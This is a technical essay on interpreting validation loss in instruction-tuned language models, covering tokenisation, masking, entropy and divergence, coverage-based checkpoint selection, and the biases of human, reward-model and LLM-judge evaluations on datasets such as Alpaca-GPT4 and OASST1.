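Model families use different tokenisers, and loss per token depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose one model splits an answer into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 nat, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.25 nats. The total loss is 100 nats in both cases, so both models assign the answer the same probability. But the second model's loss per token is 25% higher, and its perplexity is 3.49, compared with 2.72 for the first.

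The tokeniser's effect on loss per token varies with the text. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama models on four company datasets. Answers in the support dataset averaged 167 tokens for Qwen3 and 129 for Llama, while those in the security dataset averaged 998 and 1,003. If the Qwen3 and Llama models gave the same total probability to every answer, Llama's loss per token would be about 29% higher on the support data and very slightly lower on the security data. A single correction factor for each tokeniser would therefore not work.

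The usual remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of bytes the text takes up in a computer file:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If the answer in the example takes 400 bytes, both models score 0.36 bits per byte. Bits per byte works for comparing models on one text, but it is less suitable for comparing languages within OASST1, because UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. It also does not correct for differences in chat templates, which usually change along with the tokeniser.

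### Long examples and packed ones

Most programs set a maximum length and cut off whatever exceeds it. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* cut examples at 2,048 tokens, a limit that included the request. Cutting tends to raise the average loss because the later tokens of an answer have more text before them and are usually easier to predict. It also removes the answer's end marker.

GPT-4's answers in Alpaca-GPT4 are at most 512 tokens long by GPT-4's own tokenizer, so a 2,048-token limit should affect few of them. OASST1 threads are more likely to be cut. If the program cuts from the end and scores only the last reply, it can remove everything it would have scored in a long conversation. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out examples that did not fit, but their measurement therefore excludes the longest examples. The training logs for *SPECTRUM* show that no examples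 were cut, so readers can rule out the problem there.

Packing places several short examples one after another in a single sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. It should not change the loss if the code prevents the model from attending to earlier examples in the sequence, as the code for *Youtu-VL 2.0* does. Otherwise, the model processes each request after an unrelated conversation, which changes its probabilities. The loss then depends on the order of the examples, so shuffling the validation set would change it.

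### Training on the request as well

Masking the request became standard without much evidence that it produced better assistants. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers give the request a small weight in the training loss, 0.01 by default, and OpenAI suggested in its documentation that this could stabilise training when answers were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested the effect of this weight in 60 training runs, combining ten weights from 0 to 1 with two LLaMA models and three versions of Alpaca, and scored each resulting model on 13 tests.

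On the original Alpaca and the cleaned version, where answers are several times as long as requests, the study found that the weight on prompt tokens had no significant effect. The statistical model did not fit those results properly, so this is only weak evidence that the weight makes no difference. The third version reversed examples, so that the model read a long text and had to work out the instruction behind it. The weight did affect scores on this version. The best value averaged over the tests was about 0.24, but scores on the two tests that required long answers kept rising up to a weight of 1, by a total of around 20 percentage points.

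Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included the request in the loss at full weight and left out only the template text. This helped most with small datasets and with long requests paired with short answers. With 9,229 training examples from Dolly, for instance, it raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 21.5% to 30.8%.

Shi and colleagues also compared losses, scoring only the answers however the model had been trained. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the model trained on requests and answers had a training loss of 1.45, against 1.37 for the model trained on answers alone. On about 32,000 examples that neither model had trained on, the model trained on both had the lower loss, at 1.17 against 1.32. These examples came from the Tülu V2 mixture, which includes data from both OASST1 and Alpaca-GPT4. Training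 on the requests seems to have reduced overfitting, but it did not produce a better assistant in this case, as the win rates of the LIMA models were almost the same, at 32.9% and 33.1%.

Chatterjee and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, with 525 models. They varied the weights of the request and the answer separately, using five base models and three datasets, one of them cleaned Alpaca. Of the 35 settings they tried, the standard one never had the best average score over five tests in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. But if the weights made no difference and the winner were random, this would still happen in about 65% of such experiments.

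The size of some gains is better evidence. On cleaned Alpaca, Mistral-7B's average score rose from 53.2 to 64.0 with a weight of 0.6 on the request and 0.4 on the answer. The average gain across the 15 combinations was 6.55%, but this is exaggerated because the researchers picked the best setting using the same tests they report. The results are a reasonable basis for trying other weights, but they do not show that any one setting works everywhere.

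A team should compute validation loss with the ordinary mask, whatever weights it uses in training. The formula that Chatterjee and colleagues used multiplies each token's loss by its weight but divides by the unweighted number of tokens. With a weight of 0.5 on the answer and 0 on the request, the result is half the standard loss for the same model.

### Why losses on different datasets are not comparable

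Even with all these settings fixed, the loss depends heavily on the dataset. O'Neill and colleagues trained models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with many learning rates and batch sizes, then calculated how much of the variance in the final loss each factor accounted for. The dataset accounted for 56% to 87%, depending on the model family. Learning rate and batch size accounted for at most 7% each, although the researchers excluded 38 runs that did worse than the untuned model, all at the highest learning rate.

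The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the number of answer tokens, which differed by a factor of about 20 between the datasets. More tokens went with a higher loss per token. With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the length of the answers from their content, and judging by the study's figures, length does not seem to be the whole explanation. Answers in the docs dataset were about 14 times as long as those in the leasing dataset, yet the lowest losses that the researchers estimated larger models could reach with LoRA were close, at 0.35 and 0.31. Part of the difference between datasets is randomness in the answers that no model could predict.

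O'Neill and colleagues recommend comparing the improvement over the base model instead, with the same mask for both. This is sensible within one dataset, but it does not make different datasets comparable, because the dataset accounted for 69% to 88% of the variance in improvement too. Their data did not include Alpaca-GPT4 or OASST1, so the percentages may differ for those datasets, but improvement very likely still depends heavily on the dataset.

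### What a paper has to report

A reader who wants to reproduce a loss needs to know the exact version of the dataset, which examples the researchers held out, the tokeniser and template, which tokens counted, how the program treated long examples and how it averaged. This fits in a few lines. A statement for Alpaca-GPT4 might read:

> The loss is a single average, in nats per token, over all 163,000 answer tokens and end markers in 1,000 examples. The examples were drawn from the English Alpaca-GPT4 file with random seed 42, and none of their answers appear in the training set. They were formatted with the Llama 3.1 tokeniser and chat template, without a system prompt, truncation or packing.

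Researchers would remove most of the remaining ambiguity if they also published a table with one row per held-out example, giving its identifier, total loss, number of scored tokens and length in bytes. With that table, anyone could compute the average by token, the average by answer or the bits per byte, and check whether a difference between two models came from the whole dataset or from a few answers.

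## What a low loss shows about a model, and what it leaves out

Part of every validation loss is unavoidable because no model could predict the reference answers perfectly. The rest comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the distribution that produced those answers. A low loss is evidence that this difference is small on average, but it doesn't show where the difference occurs, which largely determines whether the model's own answers are good.

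### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that, for a given request, the process behind the dataset produces the answer y with probability p(y), and the model gives the same answer probability q(y). For Alpaca-GPT4, the process is GPT-4 sampling an answer, and for OASST1 it is a volunteer writing one. The model's total loss on the answer is −ln q(y), which splits into two parts:

−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln [p(y) / q(y)]

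Averaging over all the answers that the process might produce gives the expected loss:

expected loss = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of the reference answers, which measures how much they vary. The other sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference answers to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every answer the probability it has in the data. Both sums are in nats per answer, and dividing them by the average number of tokens per answer gives nats per token.

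The expected loss therefore can't be lower than the entropy. If a request has ten equally common answers, this minimum is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per answer. It would be zero only if a request always received the same answer, word for word, which is impossible for most requests to an assistant. The minimum also depends on the kind of writing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimated the entropy of several kinds of text and found it lowest for simple children's stories and highest for modern poetry.

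A dataset with one answer per request does not reveal p(y), so researchers cannot use it to calculate the entropy and the divergence separately. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the loss is still a measurable upper bound on the divergence. The loss is also an upper bound on the entropy, and a better model gives a tighter bound.

When two models are scored on the same examples, the entropy cancels out, so the difference in their losses equals the difference in their divergences. A percentage change in loss is harder to interpret, because the corresponding change in divergence depends on the entropy. For example, a drop in loss from 1.00 to 0.95 nats per token halves the divergence if the entropy is 0.90, but reduces it by only 7% if the entropy is 0.30.

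### The floor for AI text and for human text

Text from a single AI model plausibly has lower entropy than text from thousands of people, but the number of writers adds little entropy per token. For a model that had learned every OASST1 volunteer's habits, uncertainty about which of the 13,500 wrote a reply would add at most ln 13,500, or 9.5 nats, to the reply's entropy. Over an average reply of about 212 tokens, this is 0.045 nats per token. Any larger gap between OASST1 and Alpaca-GPT4 must come from the requests, or from each person's writing being less predictable than GPT-4's.

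Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human and AI answers to the same maths, programming and common-sense questions. Under two small assistant models, answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clearly lower perplexity than the human ones. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal stories with AI rewrites of them, which keeps the subject matter roughly fixed. Rewrites by GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity under GPT-2 from 22.8 to 17.7, or about 0.25 nats per token, but those by Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it only to 21.8.

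These perplexities depend on how far the model's predictions diverge from the distribution of answers, as well as on the entropy of that distribution. Language models learn from similar text, so one model may predict another's answers well even if those answers vary as much as human ones. Ren and colleagues attribute their result to familiarity.

File compression measures predictability without a language model, but the results conflict. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that AI text compresses better than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found the reverse in 200 samples, even though the AI text had lower perplexity under GPT-2. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also reported higher entropy and a more varied vocabulary in AI documents. Compression and vocabulary statistics use little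 context, so they are weak evidence about the lowest loss a model can reach when it predicts each token from everything before it.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides better evidence. The entropy of a model's text can be estimated directly from the model's probabilities. For base models writing at temperature 1, this entropy was higher than the same models' loss on human text. Since that loss is an upper limit on the entropy of the human text, the AI text must have been more varied. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and for the largest tuned models it fell below their loss on human text. This suggests that tuned models write more predictably than people but doesn't prove it, because the human text's entropy could be lower still. GPT-4 was a tuned model, so the lowest possible loss is probably lower for Alpaca-GPT4 than for OASST1,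 but nobody has measured it.

### What a perfect match would give

The best argument for using the loss to measure quality is that a model with zero divergence from a process that writes excellent reference answers would be an excellent assistant. It would write each answer as often as that process does, so no grader could tell the two apart.

The same argument extends to very close matches. If a grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, then by Pinsker's inequality the model's average score differs from that of the reference answers by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats per answer. If D is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1, but for a 200-token answer that D is only 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, D is 2 and the limit is 1, which is the largest difference possible on this scale.

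Minimising the loss also leads a model to give honest probabilities. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case in which a model chooses between two options and always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
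|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 |

For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. An overconfident model can therefore have a higher loss than a less accurate one. At 99% confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the loss of the model in the top row. Veličković and colleagues present this as a reason to distrust perplexity when choosing a model. Their complaint is fair if users see only the chosen option, but the penalty for overconfidence is useful to anyone who relies on the probabilities.

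They also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and tested it every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, lower loss went closely with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest losses. Held-out Alpaca-GPT4 examples resemble the training examples much as the new short strings did, but the requests people send to an assistant may not.

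### A lower loss with more bad answers

The divergence depends on how a model spreads its probability across answers, and some harmful spreads increase the divergence very little. Suppose two good answers to a request are equally common in the data, and a bad answer never occurs. The losses below are in nats per answer.

| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
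| Perfect match to the data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| Model C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.36 |

Model B's loss is ½(−ln 0.98) + ½(−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. Nearly all of it comes from the good answer that model B almost never gives. Model C's loss is −ln 0.35 ≈ 1.05 for both good answers. Model C has less than half the loss of model B, yet model C gives the bad answer 30 times as often.

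The bad answer's probability affects the loss only by leaving less for the good answers, and cutting each of these from 0.50 to 0.35 adds just 0.36 nats. Cutting one of them to 0.01 adds far more. The loss therefore penalises a model heavily for neglecting something in the data and only lightly for adding something that is not in it. For a user who asks once and wants a good answer, however, an added bad answer is worse than a missing good one.

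Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, gave an extreme version of this argument for models that generate images. They considered a mixture that draws 1% of its images from a good model and 99% from a model that produces noise. The mixture still gives every real image at least 1% of the probability that the good model gave it, so the loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. For an Alpaca-GPT4 answer of average length, about 162 tokens, the same increase is 0.028 nats per token. A developer would notice a rise of that size but would be unlikely to infer from it that 99% of the model's answers were gibberish.

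A model can also produce good output and still have a high loss. Theis and colleagues note that a program that reproduces stored training images gives convincing results but has a very poor likelihood on new images. Similarly, an assistant that always gave the same excellent answer to a given request would have an enormous loss on answers worded differently.

These are constructed cases, and ordinary fine-tuning does not aim for either of them. Theis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which image models with better likelihoods also fooled people more often, but they point out that all of those models had been trained to maximise likelihood. The relationship could disappear among models trained for different goals. A lower loss is therefore better evidence of assistant quality when comparing two similar fine-tuning runs than when comparing a fine-tuned model with one that has also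 been through reinforcement learning.

### One digit among two hundred tokens

The usual average loss weights every token equally, however much it matters to the reader. For example, a 200-token answer about a medicine might give the dose in a single digit. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct digit and to each of 100 ordinary wording tokens. Another assigns 0.01 to the correct digit and 0.95 to each of the wording tokens, and the two models agree on everything else. The second model's loss is 4.50 nats higher on the digit but 5.41 nats lower on the wording, so its overall loss is lower even though it will almost always state the wrong dose.

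Veličković and colleagues prove that a model can make an error while its average loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof concerns copying strings of bits. If a model confidently copies some pattern at every length, such as a string of zeros, then at long enough lengths it will copy a similar string wrongly, such as zeros ending in a single 1. Changing one bit of a very long input barely changes the model's output, so the model writes a 0 in place of the 1. The proof puts an upper limit on the loss from this mistake, so the average loss per token approaches zero as the strings get longer.

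The proof covers most current language models, and the researchers saw the same pattern, with some noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof shows only that such strings exist, not that they are common, and answers in Alpaca-GPT4 are short. The dose example is closer to the practical problem because it needs no unusual input.

### Stored text before each token, and written text

Because of teacher forcing, the loss doesn't measure how a model continues after its own mistakes, and a small error rate per token can spoil most of its answers. Suppose a model matches the reference process except that, at each step, it puts 1% probability on tokens that would spoil the answer. This adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token, to its loss. But the chance of writing 200 tokens without choosing one of these is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of answers that long go wrong. Teacher forcing has a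 similar effect on the mixture of sense and noise above. Once the program has supplied the opening words of a sensible answer, the model continues sensibly, so almost all the added loss comes from those first words.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that GPT-2 and an older type of model became increasingly uncertain about the next word as they wrote. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. Loss on the original texts stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' own writing, which measures their uncertainty about the next word, kept rising. Such a rise usually accompanies a loss of coherence.

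Larger models had a lower loss but were hardly more stable when writing articles and stories. Cao and colleagues illustrate how slow the improvement is with a rough overall trend, under which making the gap ten times smaller would take ten billion times as much data. The newer models did somewhat better than that, and the gap shrank noticeably faster with model size for programs. Loss on stored text doesn't measure any of this, because the text before each token is always correct.

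### Settings that change the answers but not the loss

Programs that run assistants rarely sample from the model's raw probabilities. They may lower the temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, or exclude unlikely tokens. Developers normally compute the validation loss from the raw probabilities, so these settings don't affect it.

In the example of the two good answers, a program that always chose either model's most likely answer would never show a user the bad one, but the losses would still be 2.31 and 1.05. How the program chooses answers therefore determines whether Model C's fault matters a great deal or not at all.

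Computing the loss after adjusting the temperature does not solve the problem. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to as little as 0.8, the entropy of the models' writing fell and their loss on human text rose. Instruction tuning had the same effects. Both changes make long answers more coherent by reducing their variety somewhat, but the loss reflects only the reduced variety.

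Measuring the perplexity of a model's output under another model is not a reliable test of quality either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for 48 combinations of models and ways of steering them toward a topic. The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency, as rated by a judge model, was 0. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is very easy to predict. The proportion of distinct words in the text, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Validation loss is different because it is computed on reference answers, but the result shows that predictable text is not necessarily good text.

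### Answers better than the reference

A model cannot lower its expected loss by improving on the reference answers. Suppose 70% of the answers to a certain type of request are right and 30% repeat a common mistake. A model that repeats the mistake 30% of the time has the lowest possible loss, 0.61 nats per answer. A model that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time has a loss of 2.07.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains this by rewriting the training rule in the form used for reinforcement learning. Only the token in the dataset gets a reward, so a better word gets no more than a nonsensical one. A reward model, by contrast, can give a high score to an answer that nobody has written before.

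Having only one stored answer per request makes the problem worse. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained models on Alpaca and other datasets. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they note that on small datasets, the standard loss makes a model favor the few answers it has seen over other plausible ones. With enough data, the model can learn what kinds of answer are possible from similar requests with different answers, which partly makes up for this.

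### The coverage account

Given all these gaps, it needs explaining why models trained to minimise this loss turn out to be so useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program that can recognise success, for instance by running code, picks the best. This works if the model gives good answers enough probability for one to turn up within N attempts. The study's measure of this is the coverage profile:

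Cov_N = probability that p(y) / q(y) ≥ N, for a request and answer drawn from the data

This is the share of reference answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data. Despite its name, it is a failure rate, so lower is better.

In the earlier example, good answer 2 has a probability of 0.50 in the data and 0.01 under model B, a ratio of 50. For any N from 2 to 50, half of the reference answers count as failures for model B and none do for model C. Coverage therefore also ranks model C first. That ranking makes sense if a later task might accept only good answer 2. In ten attempts, model C would have a 99% chance of producing it at least once, and model B about a 10% chance. If either good answer will do, model B needs only one attempt.

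Coverage and divergence both summarise ln [p(y) / q(y)]. The divergence is its average, and the coverage profile is the share of cases in which it is at least ln N. Suppose a model incurs an extra 0.5 nats per token on 1% of requests and predicts the rest perfectly. The divergence is 0.5 nats per answer if answers are 100 tokens long, and 5 nats if they are 1,000 tokens long. The model fails to cover 1% of answers in both cases, because each failure counts once regardless of the answer's length.

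Averaging per token removes the growth with length, but it also hides which answers the extra loss comes from. In the version with 100-token answers, the divergence is 0.005 nats per token. A model with 0.005 extra nats on every token of every answer has the same loss. That model gives each whole answer about 61% of its probability in the data, so it covers every answer for N = 2 and above.

Divergence limits coverage only loosely, for the same reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most D / (ln N − 1), where D is again the divergence per answer. With a divergence of 0.05 nats per token and N = 1,000, this limits failures to 17% for 20-token answers. For 200-token answers the limit is 169%, which rules nothing out because the failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

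Their main theorem avoids this step. It concerns the model with the lowest training loss, out of all the models in some class, on n independent examples. For N of at least 8, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≤ F / ln N + G

Both F and G shrink as n grows and increase with the number of different models in the class. In F, models count as different even if their probabilities differ only slightly, while in G only very large differences count. The researchers prove that the divergence sometimes grows in proportion to the length of the answers, but F and G don't have to. In this sense, training on the loss can produce good coverage well before it produces a small divergence.

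The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. Neither is true of a real language model. For ordinary gradient descent on a simplified type of model, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can still get worse with length, and that rescaling the training steps prevents this. The data must also contain good answers. The theorem therefore plausibly explains why training on the loss works, but it does not let us infer a particular model's coverage from its validation loss.

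The study used small models that searched for paths in artificial graphs, where the researchers knew the true probabilities. As training went on, the divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted their success better than the divergence did. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) later found supporting evidence in larger models, which failed to learn a behaviour through reinforcement learning if its probability was almost zero beforehand.

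### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Because coverage can get worse while the loss improves, Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a different way to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Their method compares each checkpoint with every other one and counts the held-out answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count in any of these comparisons, and the method selects the checkpoint with the lowest score.

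For example, suppose we compare two checkpoints on four held-out answers, with N = 100. One checkpoint beats the other on an answer if its total loss on that answer is lower by at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

| Held-out answer | Loss of checkpoint P (nats) | Loss of checkpoint Q (nats) | Beaten by at least 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 56 | Q |
| 2 | 50 | 56 | Q |
| 3 | 50 | 56 | Q |
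| 4 | 80 | 50 | P |
| Average | 57.5 | 54.5 | |

Checkpoint Q has the lower average loss because of its 30-nat advantage on a single answer. But checkpoint P has the lower loss on the other three answers, so P wins when the two are compared answer by answer. A team that has saved the total loss of every held-out answer can make this comparison without running the models again.

The guarantee for this method holds even if no candidate matches the data exactly. In one version, with N = 100, the winner's failure rate at 1,000 attempts is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the best candidate's failure rate at 10 attempts, 0.1, and a term that shrinks as the number of held-out answers grows. This bound is too loose to separate two good checkpoints in practice. In the graph experiment, selecting by tournament gave better checkpoints than selecting by divergence, but the study did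 not test the tournament on instruction-tuning data.

It is also designed for people who will sample many answers or train the model further. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, show that a model can improve when sampled many times while its single answers get worse. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each programming problem, asking each time for one different from those before, and then fine-tuned it on all five without checking whether they were correct. On the HumanEval+ test, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 85% to 96%. Its success rate on a single attempt fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.5%, and on a set of data-science problems it fell from 35.7% to 29.3%. Someone chatting with an assistant usually reads only one answer, so the fine-tuned model would be worse for that person than the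 original.

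## How answer quality is judged, and where the judges err

Researchers need another measure of answer quality before they can call validation loss a poor one. They mostly use human votes, scores from reward models, verdicts from judge models, and programs that check whether an answer follows a rule. All of these measures have errors, some large enough to change which of two models looks better.

### Votes and ratings by people

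Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate, which is about 64% for a model with a 100-point lead.

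A win rate does not measure whether either answer was good. In *HELM Instruct* (2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues had people score individual answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students which of two answers they preferred and whether each was acceptable on its own, meaning that it met the request without significant errors or repetition.

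People often disagree about which answer is better. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. When two people both picked a winner, they picked the same one 81% of the time. When ties counted as a third option, agreement fell to 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

### Scores from reward models

Researchers test a reward model by checking whether it scores the better of two answers higher. *RightDiff* (2026) describes two such tests. RewardBench uses pairs drawn from real conversations and training data. RM-Bench makes the weaker answer look more polished, so a reward model that relies on style will fail.

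Reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). But some favour concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where each had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. Four did better when the correct solution was concise, and the accuracy of one of them fell from 81% to 56% when the correct solution was wordy. The fifth, based on an older and smaller language model called DeBERTa, chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. A correction that subtracted points for length would make the other four worse.

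### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval compares a model with a fixed opponent on 805 prompts. Both models answer each prompt. A judge model then reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The opponent was originally text-davinci-003, which wrote the first Alpaca answers, and later GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates against the two are not comparable.

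MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, usually without seeing another model's answer, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. The untuned LLaMA-7B scored 2.74. Fine-tuning it on about 3,000 selected conversations raised this to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning therefore improved how the model answered much more than it improved the model's knowledge.

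### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) avoided judges altogether in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced the test IFEval. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, including a keyword or using no commas. The main results are the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction, which was 77% for GPT-4 in 2023, and the share of all instructions it followed, which was 84%.

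Even checks of simple rules can misjudge an answer. If a prompt requires a particular closing sentence and the model puts it in bold, IFEval's strict check can fail the answer because of the formatting marks. The loose check also tests the answer without those marks, without its first line and without its last line, and passes it if any version complies. This allows the bolded sentence but can also pass an answer that is one line over its word limit.

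IFEval checks whether an answer follows rules such as a word limit, not whether it is right. One of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. An answer naming John Gamgee passes, but an answer naming anyone else would also pass if it met the limit. High IFEval scores also may not carry over to other rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a test with new rules and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones.

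IFEval and other quality tests can also rank the same models differently. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a carefully selected part of a dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset did better on IFEval. A study of whether loss predicts quality could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used.

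### Test prompts from instruction datasets

Instruction datasets supply test prompts as well as training examples. Of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 252 come from the test set of Self-Instruct, whose method Stanford adapted to make Alpaca, and 188 come from OpenAssistant. The remaining 365 come from three other projects. *HELM Instruct* draws on the same collections and uses the opening messages of OASST1 conversations.

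A model trained on OASST1 probably has an advantage on AlpacaEval's 188 OpenAssistant prompts, because it was trained on the same kind of request. If its win rate rose by 10 points on those prompts and stayed the same on the others, its overall win rate would rise by 2.3 points. Memorising OASST1's replies would help less than it does with loss, because AlpacaEval never uses those replies and a memorised reply wins only if the judge prefers it to the opponent's answer.

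Nearly a quarter of AlpacaEval's prompts come from the project that produced OASST1, so models' losses on OASST1 may agree better with their AlpacaEval win rates than with their win rates on other people's requests. Researchers can check for this by reporting the win rate separately for each of AlpacaEval's five prompt sources and by searching the training data for the test prompts.

### The advantage of long answers

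Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length alone. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy above the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Some newer judges still favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured padded answers, while a Claude model slightly favoured the originals. These four judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they were not just choosing by length. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges chose the longer of two news summaries about 74% of the time, though the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. Some of the longer summaries may have been better.

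*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of answer length on AlpacaEval win rates by asking the same models to answer concisely or in as much detail as possible. It also introduced a win rate that corrects for length. The raw and corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers are shown here in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
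|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

probability of a win = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's overall strength compared with the opponent, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty matter for this model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer gains little from being extremely long. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the others are zero, the probability of a win is 65%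 before the correction and 50% after it.

Correcting for answer length reversed the order of two models trained on OASST1 data. The win rate of Guanaco-13B, whose answers averaged 1,774 characters, fell from 3.5% to 3.0%, while that of an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, whose answers averaged 726 characters, rose from 1.8% to 3.3%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

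Correcting for length does not remove its whole effect, as Claude 2.1's results show. The correction can also remove too much, because the extra text in a longer answer is sometimes useful.

### Is the extra detail worth having?

In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) trained one model on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers and another on the full dataset. On the 252 Self-Instruct test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the first model's answer 151 times and the second's 65 times, with 36 ties. Shen then examined 50 of the 151 wins. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the winner for being more detailed. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In 4 others, GPT-4 preferred the worse answer.

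Shen concluded that an error rate of 8% was acceptable. At that rate, about 12 of the 151 wins would be mistakes, too few to change the overall result. But Shen sampled only wins for the long-answer model, so the check doesn't measure errors in the other direction. The 33 cases also depend on what the user wants, since someone looking for a quick answer might have preferred the shorter one.

Shen also told GPT-4 to ignore length and removed level of detail from its grading criteria. Its verdicts matched the earlier ones 94% of the time. Length may have had little influence, or GPT-4 may have continued to favour longer answers despite the instruction.

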